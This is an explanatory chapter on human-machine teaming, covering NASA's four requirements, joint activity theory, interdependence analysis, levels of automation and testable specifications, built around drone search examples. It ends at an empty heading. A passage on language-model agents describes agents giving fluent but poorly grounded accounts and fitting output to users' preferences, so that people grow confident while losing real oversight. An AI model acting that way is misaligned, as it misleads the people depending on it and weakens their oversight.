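# Joint knowledge, intent prediction, goal negotiation and trust in teams of humans and autonomous systems

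## The four requirements and where they come from

Human-machine teaming is the study and practice of getting people and autonomous systems to do a job together. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions, within limits, in situations its designers did not specify in advance, such as a drone that plans its own search pattern or a rover that finds its way round rocks. Some of the field's classic evidence comes from airliner cockpits, where researchers found pilots baffled by what their flight computers were doing. Members of such a team need four things: shared knowledge, the ability to predict one another, a way to settle goals and divide tasks, and trust that matches what each can actually do.

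Suppose a volunteer is searching a wooded valley at dusk for a missing walker while a drone searches the slopes above her. A shared map shows the ground each has covered and the drone's remaining battery charge. She knows that the drone turns uphill at the end of every strip, so she doesn't look up whenever its engine note changes. The drone's planner predicts that she will keep to the stream path and sends the drone elsewhere. Then she hears what may be a whistle from a side gully and asks for the drone. It has enough charge to search either the gully or the rest of its strip, but not both. A message on her screen explains the choice and proposes searching the gully now and leaving the rest of the strip for the morning crew. She accepts. A few minutes later the drone reports that the gully is empty. She trusts the report for the open scree but not for the trees, because the drone's heat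 camera sees badly through leaves, so she searches the trees herself.

All four requirements are at work in that scene:

- Joint knowledge is what the agents all know about the task, the situation and each other, and can rely on each other to know. (An agent is any member of the team that can choose actions, human or machine.) The map counts as joint knowledge because each side can act on the assumption that the other has it.
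- Behaviour and intent prediction is forecasting what another agent will do. Intent means the goal an agent is pursuing and the plan by which it pursues it.
- Goal and task negotiation is the exchange by which agents settle or revise goals, priorities and the division of tasks. Here it took one request, one counter-proposal and a yes.
- Operational trust is the willingness, formed and revised during use, to depend on another agent for a given task under given conditions. The volunteer's trust stops at the tree line, which is where the drone's reliability stops too.

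### NASA's list

The four headings come from NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018), a short breakdown of the technology the agency needs for its autonomous systems. A leadership team for the field drew it up. The team's jobs included identifying the barriers that keep autonomy out of missions and recommending where NASA should invest or stop investing (Fong, 2018, *Autonomous Systems*). NASA (2020) then carried the four headings almost word for word into its agency-wide technology taxonomy, as items TX10.3.1 to TX10.3.4 under "Collaboration and Interaction".

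NASA defines autonomy as achieving goals while operating independently of external control, and it counts people among the possible parts of an autonomous system. A crew and spacecraft that Earth can't reach quickly can therefore be autonomous together. Engineers then have to design how the crew and spacecraft interact, which is what the four requirements address.

NASA uses the agency-wide taxonomy to solicit proposals and track investments. It gives each heading a one-sentence definition and a few examples, but no argument that the four are complete or cleanly separate. This matters for the fourth heading, building operational trust, which NASA defines as assurance that the system is "operating in a manner consistent with expectations of all elements". Its first example is the flight mode annunciator, the strip on a pilot's display that names the mode the autopilot is in. Both the definition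 and the example describe equipment, whereas trust in the ordinary sense is an attitude of the person who depends on the equipment. One can be present without the other, as when the annunciator is correct but the pilot isn't looking at it.

The later edition gives more examples under these four headings, and all the new ones involve the presence of people. NASA added predicting human responses to critical autonomy functions, allocating functions between humans, robots and a space habitat according to context, and changing the autonomy level when a crew arrives or leaves. NASA (2024) then added "Human-Machine Interaction and Teaming" to the same technology area in a minor revision.

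### Joint activity and the basic compact

NASA gives no theory of teamwork to go with the headings, but an older one fits them well. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of how two people hold a conversation to relay teams, football coaching and strangers driving on the same highway. Its subject is joint activity, meaning work in which each agent's actions depend on what the others do and all the agents intend a common result. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are working in parallel, not jointly, and so are two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end. The common result can be minimal. Drivers on a highway mostly want to reach their own separate destinations safely, but they still have to coordinate.

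On this account, the basic compact holds a joint activity together. It is an agreement, usually unspoken, to keep coordinating. Participants agree to relax some short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, to repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and to tell the others before dropping out. Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with a convoy, an example from Cohen and Levesque. Bob does not know the way home from a party, but Alice does. A go-between tells Alice that Bob will follow her, but Bob never learns whether she agreed. When she turns down a string of side streets, he may well decide that she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him. Neither has acted unreasonably. If they had spoken before leaving, Alice would have slowed down and avoided the complicated short cuts, and each would have owed the other a signal before heading off alone.

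Across their cases, the same researchers found three requirements. Members must be able to predict one another, be able to redirect one another, and have enough common ground, meaning relevant shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Common ground is the older name for joint knowledge, and an exchange during brain surgery shows how useful it can be. The patient's heart rate dropped, the junior anaesthetist corrected it, and the rate rose too high. His senior came back into the room, glanced at the monitors and remarked "Nice and tachycardic" (too fast). The junior answered that this was better than "nice and bradycardic" (too slow). The senior then knew that the fast rate came from correcting a slow one, and the two could start looking for the cause.

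In a large team, common ground can't be a single picture that every member holds. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports the criticism that people spread over a wide area hold only partial views, so performance depends on how they coordinate the parts. Some researchers locate a team's thinking in the interactions among its members instead of in shared knowledge. These objections apply less to Klein and colleagues' account than they might seem to, because it treats common ground as something that members test, update and repair. Klein and colleagues add that members with different training and viewpoints may do better because they have to reconcile those differences.

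### The ten challenges

In the same year, the four researchers and Robert Hoffman used the theory to identify ten challenges in making a machine a "team player". The challenges match NASA's headings fairly well, though each list includes items the other lacks.

| What the machine must do | Nearest of the four requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep a basic compact, including the work of maintaining common ground | Joint knowledge, though the compact underlies all four |
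| 2. Model the other members' intentions and actions | Prediction |
| 3. Be predictable, and predict others | Prediction |
| 4. Accept direction | Negotiation |
| 5. Make its status and intentions obvious | Joint knowledge and prediction |
| 6. Interpret the signals of others | Joint knowledge and prediction |
| 7. Negotiate goals | Negotiation |
| 8. Plan collaboratively, treating every plan as provisional | Negotiation |
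| 9. Help to manage attention | None |
| 10. Help to keep down the cost of coordinating | None |

Trust does not appear in the right-hand column. The group mentions it only briefly, under predictability, where they say people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms but hesitate to hand them to complicated ones. This is a reason to treat trust, NASA's fourth heading, as largely a result of meeting the other three, and to be wary of any feature meant only to make people trust the machine.

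A shorter list is also in use: observability, predictability and directability. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) supplied observability and directability. Users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it fluently when they see a need. Predictability comes from the theory of joint activity. Observability contributes to joint knowledge, and predictability is nearly the same as NASA's second heading, intent prediction. Directability, the ability of one agent to change what another is doing, covers only part of the third, goal negotiation, because giving an order doesn't require any exchange. The volunteer could have ordered the drone to the gully, but she learned the drawbacks of sending it there only by negotiating.

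That leaves attention and cost. At an Army exercise that Klein's group observed, a critical event appeared on the large shared display, and the brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure he had seen it. The commander couldn't tell from the display who knew about the event. Klein and colleagues describe a ladder of four steps for every message: the receiver must attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it, and act on it. Putting a message on a shared display doesn't ensure that even the first step happens.

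Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers interrupted pilots' checklists to ask for information, and the pilots then skipped critical steps. So a designer who has the machine report everything in order to build joint knowledge may well end up with a worse team. Attention and effort seem to be limits on how well a team can meet the four requirements, rather than a fifth and sixth requirement.

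### How the four depend on each other

Prediction depends on joint knowledge. Klein and colleagues point out that when partners share a script, even the absence of an action is informative. If my partner would do X on seeing Y, and is not doing X, then Y is probably not there. For example, if the volunteer knows that the drone hovers over any source of heat, she can conclude that its camera has detected none as long as the drone keeps moving. She could not infer this from the flight alone. Bob lacked such knowledge in the convoy. He watched Alice's driving closely, but they had no agreed plan to help him interpret it.

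Goal negotiation depends on joint knowledge and intent prediction, but its outcome can change what the team needs to know and predict. To divide the remaining work sensibly, the team needs to know what is done and what each member is likely to manage. When the drone then leaves its strip for the gully, part of the shared map is out of date, and so is any forecast of where the drone will be in ten minutes. Unless everyone affected learns of the change, even a sound agreement between two members can leave a third with wrong information.

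Someone who trusts a machine without being able to predict what it will do next has only its past record to go on, and may learn that its behavior has changed only after it causes damage. That record can be a poor guide. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* contrasts people, whose performance tends to decline gradually under load, with automated systems, which tend to break down suddenly and often without warning. If a machine is close to its limits, an hour of good performance is therefore rather weak evidence of how it will perform in the next minute.

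An aviation example from Klein's group illustrates all four requirements. Ice builds up on a wing and makes the lift uneven, and the automation compensates without showing the crew that it is doing so. When the automation nears the limit of its authority, the crew must take over late and unprepared, with an aircraft that is hard to control. The group reports that this general problem has contributed to several incidents and accidents. Because the crew does not know how hard the automation is working, they cannot foresee the handover, see no reason to renegotiate who should be flying, and keep trusting the automation when that trust is no longer justified.

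The usual fix is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein's group doubted that this works well. The threshold ignores context, so the alarm tends to come too early, when it is a nuisance, or too late. The group also saw that the requirements can conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's way of working may become harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to the machine.

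### The dispute over the word "teammate"

The terms "compact", "negotiation" and "trust" come from dealings between people, and there is a serious objection to applying them to machines. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and others argue that calling a machine a teammate misleads people about responsibility. Unlike a human teammate, the drone can't owe you anything or take the blame. If it misses the walker, those who built it, those who sent it out and perhaps those who believed its report must answer for that, and calling the drone a teammate obscures this. The word may also tempt designers to imitate a human partner when good controls would serve the user better.

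Klein's group conceded much of this in 2004. They wrote that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into a basic compact. At best, they could imagine machines joining a team as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and anticipating badly. The definition of joint activity also requires the parties to intend to work together, and it is unclear what such an intention could mean for a search drone.

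The four requirements concern interdependence, the ways one agent needs another, or can be helped by it, to do its part. Even if the drone is called a tool, the volunteer must know where it has looked, foresee where it will go, be able to redirect it, and judge which of its reports to act on. Engineers can use interdependence analysis to list these needs task by task without settling whether the drone is a colleague.

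An engineer can test a rule for signalling failure, and I think the reply holds up well on this point. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* describes computational models of teamwork, developed for groups of software agents, that contain formal commitments to the team's activity and rules for keeping every member aware of the state of the others' work. A team made only of machines can run on such rules. But following a rule is different from owing something to someone, so the critics are right that the reply does not justify calling the compact a promise. In a mixed team, a person or an organisation must therefore answer for each duty in the compact when the machine drops out without a signal. This does not weaken the four requirements. Aviation researchers have not settled the question either, and *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*,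 a NASA report, examines the meaning of teaming along with the regulations and standards that now apply.

### Agents built on language models

Software agents built on large language models, which carry out long tasks by planning, using other software and revising their plans as they go, pose a different problem for the theory. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three kinds of uncertainty. The first concerns the agent's course of action, which is harder to predict because the agent works it out during execution and no one, including the agent, can fully specify it in advance. The second concerns what the agent produces. A fluent explanation or summary may have little evidence behind it, which would make it a poor basis for joint knowledge. The third concerns what governs the agent. Its behavior may change from one day to the next because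 a vendor updates the model, someone changes its instructions or gives it new tools, or its memory of past sessions grows.

The third kind seems the most damaging to the older account. Klein and colleagues list precedent among the main ways people coordinate. Once a team has handled a situation in a certain way, everyone expects to handle it that way again. Precedent depends on having the same partner next time, so it may not hold after an update, and the people on the team may not know there was one. An update can undermine agreed goals and hard-won trust in the same way.

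Lou and colleagues frame their argument in terms of team situation awareness, which means that team members perceive what matters in a situation, understand it and anticipate what comes next similarly enough to act together. Members achieve this through shared mental models, which are compatible understandings of the task and the team that lead them to expect the same things. The theory assumes that members' understandings will converge if they keep updating each other. Lou and colleagues argue that with this sort of agent, repeated updating may widen a divergence rather than correct it, and people may share the agent's view of the situation while losing real oversight.

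This is a conceptual commentary, with no experiment behind those claims. The older theory was also less static than a quick reading suggests, since it holds that the compact needs constant renewal and common ground needs constant repair. The new doubt is whether this repair works. When a person checks her understanding against an agent that can produce a plausible account on demand, and that also models her preferences and fits its output to them, she may become more confident without being better informed. Anyone who specifies such a team can at least specify the model version, tools and instructions for which each requirement holds, and decide beforehand which changes to them require the team to be tested again.

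## Turning the four requirements into testable specifications

A tester cannot measure a requirement such as "the drone shall be predictable." To write requirements that a team can pass or fail, engineers first break the joint work into tasks. For each task they ask who can do it, who could help, and what each agent must be able to see, foresee and change for that help to work. They then write each answer as a requirement with a measure, a threshold and the conditions under which it applies.

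### A river search with two drones

This example of a small rescue team uses invented numbers to show the steps. A canoeist has gone missing in a four-kilometre river valley. One rescue operator stands at a road bridge halfway along it, with a tablet and a boat crew she can send out. Drone A searches upstream and drone B downstream. Each drone plans its own path, carries a heat camera and an ordinary camera, and can fly for 25 minutes on one charge.

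Whenever a drone goes behind a bend in the valley, it loses radio contact with the bridge for up to three minutes. It keeps searching and stores its images until the link returns. The drones can also pass messages directly to each other when no rock is between them.

### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, built a design method around interdependence. They separate hard dependencies, where the joint work can't go ahead without another agent's help, from soft ones, where the help only makes the work go better. A passing remark such as "it has started to rain" serves a soft dependency. They have the impression that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, but they give no measurements to support this.

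The method's main tool is the interdependence analysis table. On the left, the analyst lists the tasks and the capacities that each one needs, which can be knowledge, skills, abilities or resources such as battery charge. On the right, she sets out the possible divisions of roles, each with one performer and one or more supporters. She gives every agent a colour, then repeats the exercise with a different agent as performer. The colours mean different things in the two kinds of column:

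| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the task fails |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

Three rows for the river search might look like this:

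| Task | Capacities needed | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a stretch behind a bend | Flying, sensing and avoiding obstacles without a link | Drone: green | Operator: red |
| Judge whether the images show a person | Telling people from sun-warmed rocks; seeing through leaves | Drone: yellow | Operator: yellow |
| Divide the remaining ground again after a new clue | Weighing the clue; working out charge and flying time | Drones' planning software: orange | Operator: orange |

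To show how a row becomes a specification, Johnson and colleagues use a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person looking at the obstacle often could, so both agents rate yellow. If the designer decides to support this help, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), her answer must change what the robot does (directability), and the robot must reliably ask before it goes on (predictability). Fong met all three needs with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot made the decision itself.

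Only part of that specification concerns the screen. The robot's software must also detect its own uncertainty, and its path planner must accept an answer from outside. An engineer who left the table until the software was finished could add the picture fairly easily, but might have to rebuild the planner. Similarly, in the second row of the river search, the operator can correct a drone's judgement of an image only if the drone's software can accept the correction and send the drone back for another look.

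The first row produces a requirement for joint knowledge and another for prediction, even though the drone can manage alone and the operator can't help. Johnson and colleagues warn that a remedy can create new dependencies. A blind person who gets a guide dog can navigate, but now needs a way to control where the dog leads. Similarly, when the drone searches the valley out of contact, the operator doesn't know where it has searched (joint knowledge) or when it will come back (prediction), and she needs both for her next decision.

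In the third row, the planner lacks the clue and the operator can't easily work out flying times, so each needs the other. The roles can also be reversed, with the operator drawing the new search areas by hand and the planner checking them against the remaining charge. Her rating as performer would then be yellow, because she will sometimes misjudge how far a drone can get. Both versions may be worth building, even if the team rarely uses one of them.

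### What the method did in a robot competition

The main evidence for interdependence analysis comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in 2013. Each team's operator guided a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed rough ground, attached a hose to a tap, and got into a car, drove it and got out. The organisers imposed a delay of at least half a second on the link between operator and robot. Johnson's group used interdependence analysis to design its entry and won with 52 points out of 60. The runner-up among the 26 teams scored 39.

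The group's account of picking up the hose is more informative than the score. They first tried to automate the grasp by replaying a recording of a successful attempt, but this failed repeatedly. They had rated the robot red in their table for checking its own grasp, and playback gave the operator no chance to check it. They then let the operator step through the recording and see each action before it happened, but any failure still meant recording a new script. Finally, they let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the competition's five hose runs, the team played 50 scripts, and the operator had to intervene in half of them. Eight scripts failed outright, but the team recovered each time.

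The same runs show why a rarely used control can matter. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the other one percent through an older control that moved the joints individually. The group reports that they would have failed three of the five runs without the older control, which a designer going by usage figures would have removed.

None of this isolates the effect of the method, because its inventors were also its users, no comparable team worked without it, and the group also put a great deal of effort into its walking algorithm. Their robot and the runner-up's each fell 12 times. The hose story is better evidence than the win because the table points to a specific defect and the team's results improved when they fixed it, though this is the designers' own account, written afterwards.

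### The dispute over levels of automation

Engineers often specify the division of work with a level of automation instead. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At a middle level, the machine carries out its plan if the person approves. One level up, it gives her a limited time to veto the plan, and at the highest level it acts without her.

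In an earlier paper also called *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that such scales put the machine's autonomy at the centre of design, when the needs of the joint work should shape it. They also distinguish two senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency (the ability to do a task without help) and self-directedness (the freedom to do it without permission). Both vary with the task and the situation. A drone may be self-sufficient over open water but not under trees, so a single autonomy level can't describe it in both places.

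Another objection is that a level divides authority without specifying what information the agents must exchange. Suppose the river team adopts the veto rule for changes of plan and gives the operator ten seconds to object. The rule doesn't specify what she must see in order to judge the plan. It also fails when a bend in the river blocks communication, because she can't receive the plan or send a veto, and the drone would treat her silence as consent.

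Defenders of levels of automation mostly respond by claiming less for them. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the common belief that a system is either automated or not, and never intended to guide design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan's later statement that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats the level as one design choice, along with which functions to automate and when, and allows it to change during a task. David Kaber acknowledges several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes, but still offers a revised description of the levels for cars, as EE World reported in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

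Jamieson and Skraaning find this too generous. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to Kaber, they doubt that existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they ask why design guidance remains tied to a model with questionable predictive value.

If levels were never meant to guide design, as their defenders argue, then they leave out most of what a specifier needs to know. A level is a convenient label for how much authority a machine has at a given moment, and an operator may want a control that changes it. But the label can only summarise a specification, which still has to set out, for each task, what the operator sees and what happens when the link drops.

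### Interviewing the people who do the work

The colours in an interdependence table depend on how well the analyst understands the job. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to learn about the job from experts. It advises interviewing at least three to five experts for each role, for about 90 minutes each. The first half hour covers the planned system, the expert's hardest tasks and the automation already in use. The remaining hour covers specific episodes, because experts tend to give textbook answers to general questions. The questions that the guide marks as especially productive include what the expert wants the automation to tell her while it works, and whether she can describe a time when a system's behaviour confused her.

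The analysts then sort the answers under ten themes, keeping enough context for each remark to make sense on its own. The themes include common ground, predictability and calibrated trust, but not goal negotiation, so an analyst has to assemble that requirement from remarks about redirecting the machine, comparing plans and communicating goals. Interviews can reveal needs that a table drawn up in an office might miss. In the interviews for an army planning tool, for example, an expert wanted to be able to override the software's route analysis because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain.

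Analysts can base the requirements on the remarks or on the guide's list of general requirements, which McDermott's group drew from published research. One general requirement is that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks. For a robotic telescope, the group turns this into two specific requirements: the operator can change the scan pattern, and can redirect the system if it starts to close the dome. The general list is not a specification in itself. McDermott and colleagues warn that its items combine several ideas and may contradict one another, because they are not all meant for the same system.

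One weakness of interviews here is that the experts know the current system but have to imagine the new one. The guide also tells interviewers to reassure the experts that autonomy won't replace them. Interviewers may not be able to promise that, and experts who doubt it may be less frank.

### Four requirements with numbers

The telescope requirements still lack a threshold, so a telescope that took ten minutes to accept a new scan pattern would satisfy them as written. Interdependence analysis has a similar gap. Johnson and colleagues ask for "sufficient" observability, predictability and directability but give no rule for quantifying what is sufficient. The threshold has to come from the task. For example, an operator who doesn't know to within half a minute when a drone is due can't tell whether it is late or lost, and she may waste the other drone's charge looking for it.

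The three rows could produce these four requirements for the river search. The figures are illustrative, and a real team would set them from interviews and trials.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Joint knowledge | One minute after the link returns, the operator can mark on a blank map every stretch that the drone searched while out of contact, in at least 90 percent of outages. |
| Behaviour and intent prediction | While a drone is out of contact, the operator can name the bend where it will reappear, and the time to within 30 seconds, in at least 90 percent of outages. |
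| Goal and task negotiation | When the operator asks for a search that the remaining charge can't cover, the planner shows what would go unsearched and offers at least one plan that the drones can fly. With a working link, the operator and both drones hold the same agreed plan within 45 seconds, in at least 90 percent of trials. |
| Operational trust | The operator checks the images herself for at least 95 percent of "no person" reports from under trees, and for at most 20 percent of those from open gravel. |

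The joint-knowledge test uses a blank map so that it measures what the operator knows rather than what her screen shows. The trust requirement measures reliance, meaning observable dependence on the drone, because an operator may say she distrusts its reports and still not check them. It needs both limits because someone who checked every image would satisfy the first but use up the time the drones were supposed to save. The limits also assume that trials have shown the camera to be reliable over gravel and poor under leaves. If a better camera or new software changes that, an operator trained to the old limits would trust the drone wrongly.

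A threshold also determines how much testing the team must do. Suppose the engineer wants 95 percent confidence that the operator succeeds in at least 90 percent of outages. If the operator makes no mistakes, 29 test outages are enough, as long as the result of one doesn't affect the next. An operator whose true success rate was only 90 percent would succeed in 29 in a row less than one time in twenty (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the operator makes even one mistake, the team will need to run more. Raising the threshold to 99 percent would require 299 outages without a mistake, so an engineer should not choose a stricter number just because it sounds safer.

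### Looking for failures between the loops

A team could meet all four requirements and still fail in a way that the specifications don't cover. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for such failures during design. The analyst draws each agent's work as a loop with four stages: observe, orient (make sense of the observations), decide and act. The person's loop and the machine's loop may run at very different speeds. Wherever one agent's action gives the other something to observe, the analyst draws an arrow between the loops. LaMonica and colleagues introduced these paired diagrams in 2022, and Larwood and colleagues add a systematic way of examining the arrows.

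For an arrow from the machine to the person, the analyst asks whether the person will use the output as the designer intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. She then asks about the output itself:

- Accuracy: how often is it acceptable?
- Bias: do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always give the same output?
- Stability: can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
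- Uncertainty: does the system take account of how certain its inputs are, and report how certain its output is?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions it was built for?

The analyst rewrites each generic failure in terms of the actual job, then traces its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

The worked example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends where to fit an unplanned arrival into an airport's landing sequence. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. For the arrow that represents the recommendation passing to the controller, the group finds that the recommended sequence might keep changing, and that the controller might not understand it or might take too long to do so.

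They trace the effects and causes of a recommendation that makes no sense to the controller. After several such recommendations, he may stop looking at the advice at all or start accepting it without understanding it. The two possible causes they find are unusual data near the edge of the system's operating conditions and a ranking that flips when its inputs change slightly.

The causes need different remedies. A later stage of the system can reduce the flipping by keeping the old answer until the evidence has moved clearly past the switching point. For unusual data, the system could warn the controller that it is near the limits of its operating conditions, though the group admits that these limits may be hard to detect. Supervisors could also watch for odd patterns in how often controllers accept the advice.

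Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that their example does not describe a real system, that their questions are not exhaustive, and that there is no fixed procedure for the tracing. They intend the method to work alongside conventional human-factors and safety analysis. The method also gives no way to rank failures by likelihood or harm, so the analyst may end up with a long list and little idea of where to start.

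The river search shows one place where the six questions need extending, because none of them concerns the age of information. One arrow carries drone B's report of "no person in this stretch" to the operator. The question about bias should show if the drone mostly misses people under trees, and the question about stability should show if the report flickers as the camera's confidence fluctuates. But the link can also delay a correct report by three minutes. In a current of one metre per second, a person holding on to a log could drift 180 metres in that time, into water that the map shows as searched.

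Larwood and colleagues suggest a further set of questions about time-dependency. This team needs them because, in this case, the operator could meet the joint-knowledge requirement above by marking every searched stretch correctly and still send the boat crew to the wrong place. The engineer should therefore add the time of the last search to each stretch on the map, and require the operator to identify the stretches where that search is too old to rely on.

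## Building and checking joint knowledge

The river team can rely on its map of searched water only if the map is right, the operator and the drones have the same version, and each can count on the others to have it. These conditions can fail separately. In 1995, for example, the officers and the autopilot of a cruise ship worked from the same wrong position for more than thirty hours.

Here, a drone "knows" something if its software stores the information and uses it to choose actions, whether or not the drone understands anything in the human sense.

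### What the agents need to share

The idea of a shared mental model comes from research on training human teams. According to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed in 1993 that each member has up to four models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and the way the team works together. The review distinguishes these models from situation awareness. A mental model is long-term knowledge that training can provide, such as how a drone behaves when its charge runs low. Situation awareness is knowledge of the moment, such as how much charge the drone has left, which only fresh information can provide.

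For the river search, joint knowledge comes to four things:

- The task: what counts as a searched stretch, and which water to search first.
- The present situation: where the drones and the boat crew are, how much charge is left, and when someone last searched each stretch.
- Abilities and limits: the drone's camera misses people under leaves, and the operator can't watch two video streams at once.
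- Who knows what: only the operator has spoken to the canoeist's friends, and only the planning software has the flying times.

The last item lets the team work without every member knowing everything. The operator need not know how the planner calculates flying times, as long as she knows that it can and asks it for them before she promises a search.

Humans and machines on a team each need to know what the other can do. A person knows without being told that a colleague won't remember a long list after hearing it once. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) points out that a machine without a model of such limits can misjudge what its partner has taken in. For example, a drone might send twelve coordinates in one message and treat all twelve as joint knowledge from then on.

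### Knowing that the other knows

Suppose the operator wants drone B to leave its stretch and search an island, while the boat crew takes over the stretch. She sends the drone the plan. If it arrives, both know the plan, but she doesn't know that the drone has it. The drone repeats the plan back. If that message arrives, she knows that the drone has the plan, but the drone doesn't know that she knows, so it can't yet count on the boat crew to take over. She sends a confirmation, but she can't tell whether it arrived.

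If each message has a 90 percent chance of getting through, the drone has a 90 percent chance of receiving the plan. The chance that the operator learns the drone received it is 81 percent, and the chance that the drone learns she knows this is 73 percent. Sending each message several times raises all three figures, but no number of messages makes both sides certain.

To prove this, suppose that some exchange of messages guaranteed that both sides would carry out the new plan or neither would, and take the shortest such exchange. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so she acts the same way whether or not it did. The receiver must also act the same way in both cases, or the guarantee would fail. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so the exchange was not the shortest. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, after a story about two armies that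 must attack together but whose messengers may be captured.

An engineer can still choose which mistake the team makes when a message is lost. In the river search, the operator could send the boat crew only after she hears the drone's read-back, and the drone could leave its stretch only after it hears her confirmation. If the read-back is lost, the crew and the drone both stay where they are. If the confirmation is lost, they both search the same water. That wastes charge, but neither leaves a stretch unsearched in the belief that the other is covering it.

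Read-back also does more than a plain "received", because it shows whether the words came through correctly, but it doesn't show that both sides mean the same thing by them. Wray and colleagues give the example of "the threats on the left", which could mean the left of the screen or the left of a friendly aircraft. A machine could repeat the phrase perfectly and look in the wrong place. Similarly, a river's left bank is by convention the one on the left of someone facing downstream, so an operator facing upstream has it on her right. If the drone replied by highlighting the bank on her map, she would see the mistake.

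### Briefings, displays and questions

Wray and colleagues follow Herbert Clark in dividing common ground by when the agents acquire it. The agents bring some of it from training and procedures, gain some from what they have said and done together so far, and get the rest from what they perceive now. A briefing mainly supplies the first kind, messages and questions the second, and shared displays the third.

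In one air-defence example, a software agent wants to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one by eye, while the human operator wants the friendly aircraft on patrol. Several gaps in their joint knowledge could explain the disagreement. The operator may be following new tactics, under which crews ignore aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces, while the agent still follows the old doctrine. She may not have noticed the unknown aircraft. Or she may know that someone else has already targeted it, and the agent, which sees only her patrol order, may wrongly conclude that the unknown aircraft is harmless.

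Each explanation needs a different remedy: updated procedures, a prompt to look, or a reason given with the order. If a designer only lets the operator overrule the agent, the operator's decision prevails but the gap in their joint knowledge remains. Wray and colleagues consider differences in procedures, norms and perception the most pressing problems. Their ranking is informed opinion based on their own experience, the views of other specialists and procurement documents, not a count of failures.

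Briefings tend to miss what nobody thinks to mention. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment with two simulated drivers, both copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. The researchers trained one copy on US driving rules, so it moved right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, so it moved left. Another model described a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind, and each driver chose a move. The two moves blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

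The researchers call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. They also trained the drivers to conflict, so the 31 failures can't be used to estimate how often such clashes would happen on a road. But a test of either driver alone would have passed it, since each followed its own rules correctly and lacked only knowledge about the other. One message beforehand could have settled which side to take, though Hammond and colleagues note that agents may have to act too fast for that. The river team would face the same risk if it borrowed a second drone from another maker, so its briefing should include what each drone does when another aircraft gets in its way.

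Once the work begins, displays and status messages replace the briefing. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes a drone system whose software receives messages from the operators and the drones and builds running models of the mission. Many of these models feed the operators' displays. To explain a decision that involves several drones, the system first collects the current state of each one. This puts the information in one place, but the screen doesn't show who has taken it in, which was also true of the brigade commander's shared display.

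Wray and colleagues propose that the machine itself should keep track of joint knowledge, using one model of what it knows, another of what its teammate probably knows, and a third of what it believes they both know. When the models differed in a way that affected the task, the machine could ask or explain. They have not yet tested this design. Its weak point is the second model, because a machine that wrongly concludes the operator has seen a warning may not mention it.

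### How much to tell

Telling everyone everything would reduce that risk but could add to workload. If two drones each sent a status message every five seconds, the operator would receive 24 messages a minute, and one about a failing battery would be hard to pick out. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends showing the pilot the machine's information, the reasons for its advice, its next step and its degree of certainty, but warns that indiscriminate disclosure can add to the pilot's workload.

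A sensible compromise for a small team is to keep all information available on request but send unprompted only what could change the receiver's next decision. For example, the map would show a drone's charge, and the drone would send a message only when it could no longer finish its stretch. The operator will then take silence to mean that nothing has changed, so she also needs a steady signal that the link is working. Without it, she couldn't tell whether a silent drone had no news or had lost its link behind a bend.

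### Repairing it after a break

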